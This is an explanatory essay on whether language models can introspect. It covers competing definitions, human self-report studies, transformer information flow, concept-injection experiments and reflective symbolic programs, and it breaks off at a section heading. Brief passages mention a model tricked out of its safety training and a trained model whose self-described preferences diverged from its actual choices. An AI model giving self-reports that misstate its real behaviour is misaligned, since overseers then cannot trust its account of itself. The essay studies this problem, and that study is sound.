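# Can AI Systems Inspect Their Own Internal States? What Access Requires and Whether It Carries Over Between Architectures

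## What it means for a machine to inspect itself

Introspection is how people learn about their own current thoughts, feelings and sensations without watching their own behaviour or asking anyone else. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce sentences that look like introspective reports, for example that they are unsure of an answer, prefer one task to another, or did a sum in a certain way. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how often such sentences carry information about the program's internal workings. A program that reported reliably on its own workings would be easier to check and correct, while one that only sounded reliable would mislead the people checking it. The dispute is about which information reaches the report and by what route, and it leaves open whether any such program is conscious.

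A model might print the sentence "I notice a thought about bread." This is a self-report, an output that makes a claim about the system's own internal state. An internal state is any value that the system computes or stores while running and that is not part of its visible input or output. Even if the claim is true, and a pattern of numbers that stands for bread was active as the model wrote, something other than that pattern could have produced the sentence.

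A model's self-report could have come from training text, which is full of people describing what is on their minds. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan attributed the whole account to mimicry of human writers.

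A model can also draw an accurate self-report from the prompt. If the user has been asking about sourdough, anyone could guess that the model is representing bread. The model may also have just written three sentences about loaves, which it can read as any reader can. Or the report can make itself true, since a model that prints "bread" will compute a bread pattern when it processes that word. None of these cases is introspection, which for a machine means producing an accurate self-report that was caused by the state it describes, through a route that stays inside the machine.

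### How people know their own minds

Philosophers have argued about human introspection for centuries, and current definitions of machine introspection borrow from that argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), almost all philosophers agree that introspection concerns only one's own mental states, in the present or very recent past. They disagree about whether it must be direct, take effort, or detect a state that was already there, a requirement the self-fulfilling bread report fails to meet.

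The oldest account of introspection is that it is an inner sense. Locke and Kant both compared it to perception, and David Armstrong described it in 1968 as a "self-scanning process in the brain". Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later proposed an almost mechanical version, in which a belief is a representation stored in a "belief box". A monitoring mechanism copies the representation, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and stores the result as a new belief. Alvin Goldman objected that they had not explained how the mechanism tells a belief from a desire.

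On David Rosenthal's rival account, one is aware of being in a state by having a higher-order thought that one is in it, not by perceiving it. This avoids an awkwardness in the perceptual account, which needs a sense modality that, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, doesn't exist. Both accounts need a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents something about another internal state and not only about the world. For example, a pattern for "a thought about bread is present" is second-order, while a pattern for "bread" is first-order.

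A third group holds that people mostly know themselves as they know others, by inference from behaviour and circumstances. Its most famous evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it, although nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs.

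One of Nisbett and Wilson's less famous studies bears more closely on machines. They gave 152 students a harrowing extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some of the copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description were sure it had added to the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Students who had read the description were no better at judging its effect than those who only imagined reading it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that such reports rest on everyday theories about what causes what, and are correct when the theory happens to fit the case.

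Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people have access to the causes of their behaviour, but allowed that people know their own attitudes and sensations with near certainty. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings of their stockings study mistake the proper targets of introspection. The same distinction applies to machines. "I notice a thought about bread" reports a state, while "I chose bread because it came last in the list" reports a cause. A system could be very bad at reporting causes and still be able to report its states.

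### The working parts of a language model

The idea of an internal route depends on how a language model works. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers that run in order. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. At each token position, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads that list and adds its output to it. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called activations. Attention is the part of a layer that fetches information from earlier positions and writes it into the stream at the current one. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. A setting called temperature controls how random the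 pick is.

So information about bread can move internally, up through the network's layers and across positions by attention, or externally, when the model outputs a word and receives it back as input text. The reporting path is the chain of computation that carries information from an internal state to the words of a report.

Researchers read activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train separately. They train it on the activations for many sentences, some about bread and some not, and it learns which combinations of numbers go with bread. A working probe proves that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To change activations, researchers add a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the network towards a concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made one for capital letters by recording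 a model's activations on a prompt typed in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. In concept injection, researchers add such a vector to a running model and then ask the model about its state.

Training comes in two stages, and self-reports depend on both. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may answer a question with another question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, first with sample dialogues and then, usually, with comparisons of better and worse answers. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, illustrates the proportions with about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 0.6 billion tokens of sample dialogue. Šekrst also points out that nobody checks what the model learns to write about itself during post-training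 against its internal states.

### Four definitions and one sentence

Comșa and Shanahan, of Google DeepMind, have the loosest of the current definitions. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process that links the state to the report. They reject the elephant poem because they see no such link, but they accept a case in which the state affects the report through visible text. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" and answered "high". Temperature affected the style, and the model judged the style correctly. The bread report also meets their definition, even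 when the model has inferred it from its own three sentences about loaves.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes, and he correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection. Their own definition requires privileged access: introspection is any process that yields information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any process "with equal or lower computational cost" that is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

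The definition needs its clause about computation because anyone who holds a copy of a network can recompute every activation in it and train a probe for bread, so an outsider with unlimited computation could always match the model. Under the clause, a model introspects if it can tell with little computation what an outsider would need a computationally intensive probe to find out. Song and colleagues mean the amount of computation, not the price or speed of the hardware, and they would allow an amendment to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of one neuron. Oddly, the definition implies that a model can stop introspecting, though nothing in it has changed, because somebody invents a probe that needs less computation.

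Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to is accurate and ungrounded.
3. Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's own sampled output. A model that infers from its strange earlier replies that a user has tricked it out of its safety training fails here.
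4. Metacognitive representation: the model has registered the fact about its own state internally before, or while, it produces the words.

Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with a model that is asked what it is thinking about while the neurons that push it to say "love" are stimulated. It begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is accurate, it depends on the stimulated state, and the influence stays inside the network. But the model does not recognize the state until it has produced the word. The report about bread could arise the same way. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought. A push towards "bread" does not by itself produce the word "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests an extra step in which the network has registered something about its own condition. Lindsey calls this evidence indirect and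 does not claim to have found the representation itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even a correct "yes" suggests so much. They set two conditions for introspection, privileged access (here meaning that the report draws on internal states beyond what the input alone provides) and second-order computation. Every network computes with its activations, so even one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative reads its own internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule would detect interventions reliably, through a direct internal cause, but it would contain no representation of a thought as a thought. They compare what is missing to reflection in programming, which lets a program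 obtain a description of its own running state and act on it, whereas an ordinary program only uses the values in its memory.

The table applies the four definitions to five ways in which "I notice a thought about bread" might come about.

| Origin of the sentence | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from training text | No | No | No | No |
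| Guessed from a prompt about baking | No | No | No | No |
| Read off the model's own earlier output | Yes | No | No | No |
| A bread pattern pushes out the word "bread" | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| The network represents that a thought about bread is present, and reports from that | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The second row is harder to apply in an experiment than in theory. A prompt about baking produces the bread pattern and also gives the model grounds for guessing that the pattern is there, so nobody can tell from the transcript which of the two led to the sentence. To find out, an experimenter has to change the pattern while keeping the prompt the same. The "probably" entries depend on the resources an outsider would need to learn the same thing.

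Each column's definition of introspection requires different evidence. Comșa and Shanahan require only an accurate transcript with a plausible causal explanation. Song and colleagues require a comparison between the model and an outside observer. Lindsey's second and third criteria require intervening on activations. The last row requires knowledge of the mechanism, since the threshold rule and a true self-monitor can output the same words. Much of the disagreement over whether models introspect is about which definition to use.

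Other papers define introspection differently. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) treats it as hidden reasoning over a model's own policy, meaning its tendencies to respond in one way or another, so the natural report would be "if you asked me for a food, I would say bread". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) requires grounding and faithfulness, which is accuracy about the model's actual behaviour, but no separate second-order condition. It also shows that a model's reports can fail to match its behaviour. In its experiment, a model was trained to choose products on behalf of invented characters with hidden preferences. Partway through training, the model's choices already followed the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the preferences it described matched its own choices poorly (about 0.25). More training on choices alone raised the second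 figure to 0.83. In the terms used above, the early model had a state that steered its decisions but no path for reporting it.

### Whether there is anyone to do the introspecting

Even if a system has all of this machinery, one can still object that it is unclear whose states its report describes. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that introspection gives self-knowledge, and that self-knowledge needs a self that lasts. A person who looks inward is the same subject throughout, held together by memories, beliefs and intentions that cause one another over time. A chatbot conversation has nothing comparable. Each step is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and the steps are joined by a written record that the system reads afresh. Comșa and Shanahan also recognise this difficulty, since a model given another model's conversation history will carry on as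 though it had been there all along. Zakharova compares a chatbot's first-person voice to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of inner life even though nobody lived it.

Her second argument is that people cannot mistake whose feeling they are introspecting. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong about the feeling, but cannot sensibly wonder "someone is hungry, but is it me?" That question does arise in the temperature case, because the model judges a piece of text and would judge another system's text in the same way. Zakharova's third argument is that a purely functional definition of introspection is too broad. It would include a smart heating system that monitors every room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, even though such a system does not introspect.

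The first functional reply is to shorten the time span. Comșa and Shanahan require the state and the report to occur within a single response, which they treat as one operation of one entity. Zakharova concedes that some would accept a subject that exists for a single forward pass and introspects within it, and relies on the other two arguments against them. The argument from misidentification is strong against the temperature report, where all the evidence is public text. It is much weaker against a report that depends on activations in the run that produces it, because those cannot be obtained from another system's text. The heating system's thermostats represent rooms, but unless the system also has a state about its own readings, it fails the second condition of Singh and colleagues. The example therefore counts against the loosest functional definitions but not the stricter ones.

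When a model writes "I", it may not be referring to itself. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* observes that nearly every "I" in a model's training text refers to somebody else, and that a model continuing a Reddit thread has no reason to attribute its own states to the next commenter. Šekrst requires a machine's statement to be about that machine, and connected to the state it reports, before it can count as evidence about the machine's internal states. None of the small models in Šekrst's study (up to 1.4 billion parameters) met both conditions.

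None of this shows that a language model has a self, and anyone who uses "introspection" to mean self-knowledge in Zakharova's full sense can fairly decline to use the word here. The functional question remains. If the bread report appears when the bread pattern is present in this run, and disappears when an experimenter removes the pattern while keeping the visible text fixed, then the report carries information about this run, regardless of what "I" refers to.

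### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Testing that kind of dependence requires counting, but raw counts are misleading. Suppose an experimenter plants a pattern such as "bread" in a model on 100 trials, runs 100 sham trials in which nothing is altered, and asks on each trial whether the model notices anything unusual. Reporting that something was altered is detection, reporting what it was is identification, and reporting where it was is localisation. The hit rate is the share of altered trials on which the model says yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sham trials on which it says yes.

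Model A answers yes on 20 of the altered trials and none of the sham trials. Model B answers yes on 90 of the altered trials and 85 of the sham trials. Because B answers yes on nearly every trial, its answers give very little information about whether anything was altered, even though it has more than four times as many hits as A. A misses most alterations, but its yes answers are credible.

Psychologists built a measure for this situation to study perception. It is called d-prime, and it separates how well someone tells two kinds of trial apart from how readily they say yes:

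d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. For model A, z(0.20) is −0.84. Its false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z, and the usual remedy is to count zero false alarms as half of one, which gives a rate of 0.005 and a z of −2.58. The difference, d′, is about 1.7. For model B, the two z values are 1.28 and 1.04, so d′ is about 0.25. A d′ of 0 means that the answers do not separate altered trials from sham trials.

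When there are no false alarms, the half-count makes d′ depend partly on how many sham trials the experimenter ran. If model A had kept its hit rate of 20% and still had no false alarms over 1,000 trials of each kind, its d′ would have been about 2.4. Readers therefore also need the number of sham trials to interpret d′.

A plain yes or no also discards information, because the network computes a probability for "yes" before it answers. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) uses such graded scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial scores higher than a randomly chosen sham trial. If two altered trials score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sham trials score 0.5 and 0.1, the altered trial scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.4 and 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores follow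 bell curves of equal width, model A's d′ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89 and model B's to about 0.57.

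## Self-description in logic and in symbolic programs

In 1938, before there were electronic computers, the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can always get hold of its own text. His recursion theorem concerns computable procedures that take two things, the text of a program and some further input. For every such procedure f there is a program e such that, on every input x,

e(x) = f(e, x)

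The program e runs on the left side and appears on the right as text that f works on. So for any computation on a program's text, such as printing it, counting its characters or searching it for mistakes, there is a program that performs that computation on its own text.

The obvious way to write such a program fails. If it contained a full copy of its text, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Two lines of the language Python get round this:

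```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s, with a gap marked %r. In the template, \n stands for a line break and the doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is exactly these two lines. The program avoids the regress by storing the template once and using it twice, as the pattern to print and as the text that fills the gap. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

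*Self Aware Programs*, an online tutorial, gives a much shorter example in the old language GW-BASIC. The whole program is "10 List", and it prints itself because the List command prints whatever program is in memory. If someone adds a comment as a second line, List prints the comment too. The Python program with a comment at the end still prints only its original two lines, because nothing in it reads the program's code. Its original output was correct only because its author had worked out the right template, so by Lindsey's criteria that output was accurate but ungrounded.

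In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates Kleene's result with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a board. The robot sees its own mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for the reversal. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot needs no smaller robot inside it. For programs without mirrors, Case describes a "quiescent" self-model, which the program obtains much as a single-celled organism replicates itself. He also reports a result by his student Jim Royer that self-reference and if-then-else cannot be built from each other, but together can build any control structure.

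### Questions about its own future

A program that has its own text may still be unable to work out what it will do. John McCarthy (2006), the designer of Lisp, wrote in a message to a mailing list that a program can examine itself unless somebody takes special steps to prevent it, and that it could find many of its own bugs that way, such as conditions under which it would divide by zero. But he noted that no program can always decide whether a version of itself with unlimited memory will ever halt.

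Kleene's theorem gives a short version of Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. Then one could write a program that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and loops forever if H outputs "halts" but halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about this program either way. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every question about what programs do, except questions with the same answer for all programs.

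Real machines have limited memory and time, so McCarthy added a finite version. A program D can always find out whether another program halts within n steps, since it can run that program for n steps. But D cannot always answer in far fewer than n steps. If it could, a program could use D to predict its own behaviour and still have enough steps left to do the opposite.

The same construction applies to a single choice. A machine must announce "left" or "right" and then move. If its rule is to move opposite to its announcement, either announcement will be false, no matter how much of its own mechanism the machine can read. An outside observer with a copy of the machine can predict this particular choice correctly every time, as long as the prediction is kept secret from the machine.

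The machine fails because it makes its announcement before the move, and the announcement affects the move. If the announcement had no effect, the argument would not rule out a true one. If the rule were to go wherever the announcement points, either announcement would be true. A language model's announcements do affect what it does next, because they become part of its input.

These limits apply to forecasts and to procedures that must be right about every program, but they do not prevent a machine from reporting its current state.

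### More states than reports

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for both classical and quantum-mechanical systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates it in terms of parts and wholes. If two states of the whole leave the observing part in the same condition, that part cannot tell them apart, and at least one such pair always exists. In the classical case, such a pair exists because the part has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

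For a digital machine, this follows from counting states. Suppose a machine has 8 bits of memory, and 3 of them hold its report on itself. The memory has 2⁸ = 256 possible states and the report has 2³ = 8 possible values, so each value is compatible with 32 states of the whole machine. In general, if n bits of memory include a report of k bits, each report is compatible with 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states, which is more than one whenever k is smaller than n.

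Using four of the eight bits for work and the other four to copy them only partly avoids this limit. The report can then describe the working half completely, but half the memory is no longer available for work. The copy is also correct in only 16 of the machine's 256 possible states. A report of 0110 looks the same whether the working bits are 0110 or the copying has failed, and the machine would need further bits to record which.

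A language model's internal state can hold far more information than a report can carry. If a transformer's residual stream holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it has 65,536 bits at one layer and one token position. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits, so a report of 100 tokens carries at most about 1,660 bits, or a fortieth as much. Not every pattern of activations can occur, since the activations follow from the text the model has read. But prompts of 1,000 tokens can still produce up to 2¹⁶⁶⁰⁰ different states, and the report can distinguish at most 2¹⁶⁶⁰ of them. Any report on a running state must therefore be selective, and either a designer or a training process must determine which differences between states it preserves.

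Self-printing programs, or quines, are consistent with all of this. A quine prints the same text on every run. It doesn't distinguish one state from another, so it needs no bits to record which state it is in. A program's text can also be very short compared with the number of states the program passes through. For example, a two-line loop can count to a billion. The printout, like the writing on Case's board, takes up no room inside the program.

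A complete snapshot of a running program is possible under similar conditions. A debugger can stop the program and copy all of its memory to a separate store that is at least as large. The snapshot describes the program only as it was when it stopped.

### Turning a running program into data

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) designed 3-Lisp, a language that let programs take such snapshots of themselves. This ability is called reflection, and Singh and colleagues use it as their model for second-order representation.

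A language like Lisp has an interpreter, a program that reads and runs other programs. At any moment the interpreter has an expression to work on and two structures that Smith's design makes visible to the program being run. The environment records what each name in the program stands for. The continuation records what remains to be done once the current expression has a value. In most languages, a program depends on these structures but cannot refer to them.

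Suppose a program must print a quantity multiplied by a price. When it needs the price, it calls what Smith called a reflective procedure. The interpreter suspends the calculation and passes the procedure a description of it as ordinary data. In the environment, the quantity is 3 and the price has no value yet. The continuation amounts to "multiply by the quantity, then print". The reflective procedure can read both and change either. It might set the price to 4 and resume the calculation, which then prints 12, or discard the continuation, in which case nothing prints.

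The reflective procedure is itself a program, so some interpreter must be running it. According to *3-lisp*, an online summary of the language, a reflective procedure runs one level above its caller. That level has its own environment and continuation, which another reflective procedure can inspect from the level above, and so on to any height. Smith therefore defined 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one beneath it, and then showed that a finite machine can implement it. Maes explains in *Computational Reflection* (1987) that, in practice, such towers end with a second interpreter, written in another language, which runs the circular interpreter and must behave exactly as it would.

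A reflective procedure receives a description of the state that would have existed if every step had run through Smith's written model of the interpreter. The machine underneath may therefore work quite differently, as long as the description fits and changes to it take effect.

Smith drew several conclusions that hold beyond Lisp. One is that a process has to step back to reflect, so it examines its state "just a moment earlier". Smith could make no sense of a process thinking about the fact that it is at that very instant thinking about itself. Another is that reflection depends on a theory. Environments and continuations are concepts from one standard account of Lisp, and other accounts do not use environments. A language built on one of those accounts would give its programs a different but equally correct description of the same run.

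He also thought that reflection had to be built into the core of a language. Any general-purpose computer can run a model of itself, but the model does not affect the computer unless something connects the two. Smith's example is a program that repairs circuits and should follow the rule "unless you have been told that the power supply is broken, assume it works". A reasoning program given that rule as a sentence of logic will draw correct conclusions about reasoners that make such assumptions, but will not make the assumption itself.

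Maes made this connection part of her definition of a reflective system, which must contain structures that represent aspects of itself and be *causally connected* to those aspects. She illustrates causal connection with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If somebody pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system has the same two-way link with its description of itself.

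Maes found reflection in ordinary software, such as programs that keep statistics on their own performance or trace their own steps. In one of her examples, a rule-based program chooses among many rules, and a programmer adds one that prints whichever rule currently has the highest priority, along with the data that matched it. The printed line is a simple self-report, and it is grounded in Lindsey's sense because it depends on the actual choice.

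Maes describes two ways designers can secure the causal link. In procedural reflection, which 3-Lisp uses, the self-description is the interpreter that runs the system, so it cannot become inaccurate. But the same code has to be clear enough to reason about and fast enough to run. In declarative reflection, the self-description is a set of separate statements, for instance that a computation must finish within a certain time, and the interpreter has to find a way to make them true. This allows more interesting descriptions, but Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could make it work.

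Smith pointed out that a 3-Lisp program can set x to 3 and test whether x is 3, but cannot assert that x is 3. This limitation matters for self-reports because the program can obtain a full description of its own state, but a programmer has to supply whatever turns that description into a claim.

### Stored reasons and recorded failures

Other researchers gave programs only the information about themselves that would help them reason. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, built at MIT in the late 1970s, stores the reasons for each belief. Each reason has two lists, one of beliefs that must be held and one of beliefs that must not be. A belief stands as long as both lists are satisfied for at least one of its reasons.

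This is enough to implement Smith's rule about the power supply. The belief "the power supply works" has a reason whose second list contains "the power supply is broken". Another belief, "the fault is in a capacitor", is based on the beliefs that the radio is silent and that the power supply works. If a technician enters that the power supply is broken, the system withdraws the belief that it works, and then the belief about the capacitor, which has no other support. When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces the stored reasons back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one of those assumptions.

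Such a system can also explain why it believes something by printing the chain of reasons. Whereas the students in Nisbett and Wilson's detergent study explained their choices with a plausible theory, Doyle's system prints the records that determine whether the belief stands. If a reason on the printout fails and the belief has no other support, the system drops the belief. The printout is therefore an accurate report of a cause, but it covers only the reasons that the attached problem-solving program supplied. For example, the records would not show that the program tried the capacitor first because of the order in which somebody had typed its rules.

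In Soar, an architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, a program examines its own reasoning only when it gets stuck. Soar works by choosing one operator (a possible next step) after another. Rules propose operators and state preferences among them, and a fixed procedure uses those preferences to try to pick one. If it can't, because two operators tie or conflict or because no rule proposes any, Soar reaches an impasse. It then opens a subgoal and writes the kind of impasse and the operators involved into working memory. Maes counts Soar among the reflective architectures because its rules can respond to an entry about the state of the inference process just as they respond to entries about the outside world.

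Once the impasse is in memory, Soar works on it by ordinary problem-solving. For a tie, the rules may try out each operator in simulation and compare the results. When this yields a preference, Soar makes the original choice and removes the subgoal. It also builds a new rule from the facts the solution depended on, so that it can avoid the same impasse later. But Soar's rules can read only working memory, not one another. A Soar program can therefore report that two options tied, but it can report the rules that made them tie only if a programmer has put a separate description of those rules into memory.

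Michael Cox's Meta-AQUA, from the 1990s, kept a record of its reasoning and used it to learn from mistakes. The program read short stories and tried to explain surprising events in them. In the best-known example, a police dog at an airport barks at a passenger's luggage. The program's knowledge base included the rule that dogs bark at living things, so the program treated the barking as an anomaly. Its explanation was that the luggage threatened the dog. Later in the story, it turns out that the dog had detected drugs.

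Meta-AQUA then examined the trace of its reasoning, which contained the anomaly, the question it had raised, the strategy chosen for answering that question and the resulting explanation. It compared this trace with a library of patterns that linked kinds of reasoning failure to their usual causes. The matching pattern showed that the program's rule about what dogs bark at was too narrow and that the right explanation was missing from its knowledge. The program set a learning goal for each problem and chose a suitable learning method. The trace let it work out where its reasoning had failed, which a wrong answer alone would not have shown.

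MIDCA (metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture), which Cox and colleagues developed in the 2010s, runs this kind of monitoring as a permanent second cycle. The first cycle perceives the world, interprets it, selects goals, plans and acts, and records each phase's inputs and outputs in a trace. The second cycle perceives this trace instead of the world and compares it with expectations, such as that the planning phase will return a plan for every goal. When an expectation fails, the second cycle can change the first, for example by replacing the goal that has no plan.

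### McCarthy's list

What all this might add up to is the subject of a review by McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, of a book in which the physicist Roger Penrose denied that computers could be aware of anything. McCarthy imagined a robot whose knowledge consists of sentences in a logical language. A small part of its memory, which he called its consciousness, holds the sentences currently in use for reasoning. The robot is aware of itself when sentences about its own mind appear there. He listed what it should be able to observe:

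- its body, and internal variables such as the state of its power supply;
- whether it knows something, such as a person's telephone number, or could work it out;
- a journal of physical and intellectual events, so that it can refer to its past beliefs and actions;
- its goals and how they are structured;
- its intentions, which let it ignore possibilities that they rule out;
- how it arrived at its beliefs, and why it does not believe some other thing;
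- its whole mental state up to the present, as a single object that it can reason about;
- which goals it can achieve now, and what choices it has.

If the robot knows the telephone number, or can deduce it, it can establish that by a straightforward deduction. Concluding that it does *not* know the number is harder, because it must show that the number does not follow from its beliefs. Everything follows from inconsistent beliefs, so showing this would also show that its beliefs are consistent, and Gödel proved that a sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore has the robot draw only the weaker conclusion that the number does not follow from its beliefs if they are consistent.

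The entry about the whole mental state is consistent with the counting argument, because referring to a state takes far less information than describing it. A robot can give "everything I believed yesterday" a short name and reason about it without being able to tell that state from every other one.

No program had all of this at the time. McCarthy (1995) wrote in the abstract of a companion paper, *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, that some programs had parts of it. Doyle's system kept the reasons for its beliefs and could answer "why don't I believe this?" by showing which reasons were missing or had failed. Meta-AQUA had a kind of journal.

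### What the built systems share

The symbolic systems differ widely in purpose, but each has a description of part of its own state, a causal link that keeps it true, and a process that uses the description.

| System | What it describes | What keeps the description true | What uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Lisp | The environment and continuation of a suspended calculation | The interpreter supplies it and resumes from it | Reflective procedures |
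| Truth maintenance | The reasons for each belief | The same records determine which beliefs stand | Belief revision and explanations |
| Soar | The kind of impasse and the operators involved | The selection procedure writes it when selection fails | Ordinary rules working on a subgoal |
| Meta-AQUA | Each attempt to explain an event | The reasoning process writes the trace as it runs | Diagnosis of failures and choice of learning methods |
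| MIDCA | What each phase took in and put out | Each phase leaves a trace | A second cycle that can change the first |

The causal link is stronger in 3-Lisp and Doyle's system than in Meta-AQUA. In the first two, the description also controls what the program does next, so an error in it would show up in behaviour. Meta-AQUA's trace is closer to a log. If a programmer changed how the program chose its strategies but forgot to update the step that writes the trace, the trace would still be readable but would be false. Self-report requires only that the state affect the description, while self-correction also requires that the description affect the state.

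*Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004) gives one formula for a machine that knows it will be aware of a low battery whenever the battery is low, and another for a machine that knows it may not be, perhaps because a sensor has failed. The second machine has information about how reliable its own reporting path is. McCarthy thought such sentences, about what the machine would notice and when, would be more useful than a bare "I am aware that I am aware".

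These systems could report only what their designers had chosen to represent. A 3-Lisp program could describe its continuation because Smith's theory of Lisp included continuations. Meta-AQUA could not diagnose kinds of failure missing from its library. McCarthy wanted the theorem prover SNARK to observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. SNARK's memory would have held the lemmas, but a programmer would still have had to add the concept of wasted repetition and a step that checked for it.

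McCarthy noted in 2004 that every component of a machine's state can be made readable to the program running on it, which gives programs the potential for much greater self-awareness than people have. But he held that nobody can express what a robot knows about its situation in terms of raw machine states. A program that reads its own memory gets numbers, and it can report a belief or an intention only if something has already established which of those numbers constitute a belief or an intention.

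## Which internal states a network's output can draw on

The designers of 3-Lisp and Soar decided which parts of its own state a program could describe. Nobody decides this for a neural network, where any paths from internal states to reports form during training. Training can only use the connections that the network's design provides. Those connections determine which internal values could affect a report, so one can identify these values from the design without running the model. This analysis shows which reports are possible, but not whether any model makes them.

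### Paths through a transformer

Picture a transformer as a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer, starting with layer 0 at the bottom. Let x(t, l) stand for the residual stream at position t just after layer l. The next layer up works on x(t, l) and on whatever attention fetches from the same row at earlier positions. So

x(t, l + 1) depends only on x(1, l), x(2, l), …, x(t, l)

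An activation can therefore affect only higher layers, at the same position or later ones. Information that moves to a later position must also move up a layer, because attention reads from one layer and writes to the next.

In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist compares a transformer to a program that can read each block of its memory only once, at a fixed point in its run. Early in the run, it can read only results that took little computation. By the time it can read heavily processed results, it has few steps left to use them. Transformers are designed this way because it makes training faster. Given a finished text, a transformer can process all positions at once, one layer at a time. If layer 0 could read what layer 60 had computed for the previous word, the network would have to finish each word before starting the next.

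While generating text, a transformer stores what attention may need later in a key–value cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes one step of generation as

(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the incoming token, hₜ is the cache and oₜ is the output of the last layer. The next step receives the cache and the chosen token but not oₜ, so whatever the last layer computes can reach later steps only through that token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the cache and the incoming token together determine the next state, so there is no other hidden channel.

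When a model chooses a word, the next step receives the word but not the probabilities behind it, so it has no direct record of whether the choice was close or nearly certain. The model can only re-estimate this from the cache, which still holds most of what led to the choice. The weights that attention gives to earlier positions are also lost. Only the weighted sum enters the residual stream, so a model that reports which words it relied on has to infer them from that sum.

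The cache still carries a lot of information about the model's earlier states, so a model can report on them without relying on visible text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models can detect a concept that experimenters planted only while the model was processing an earlier turn of the conversation.

### A 62-layer example

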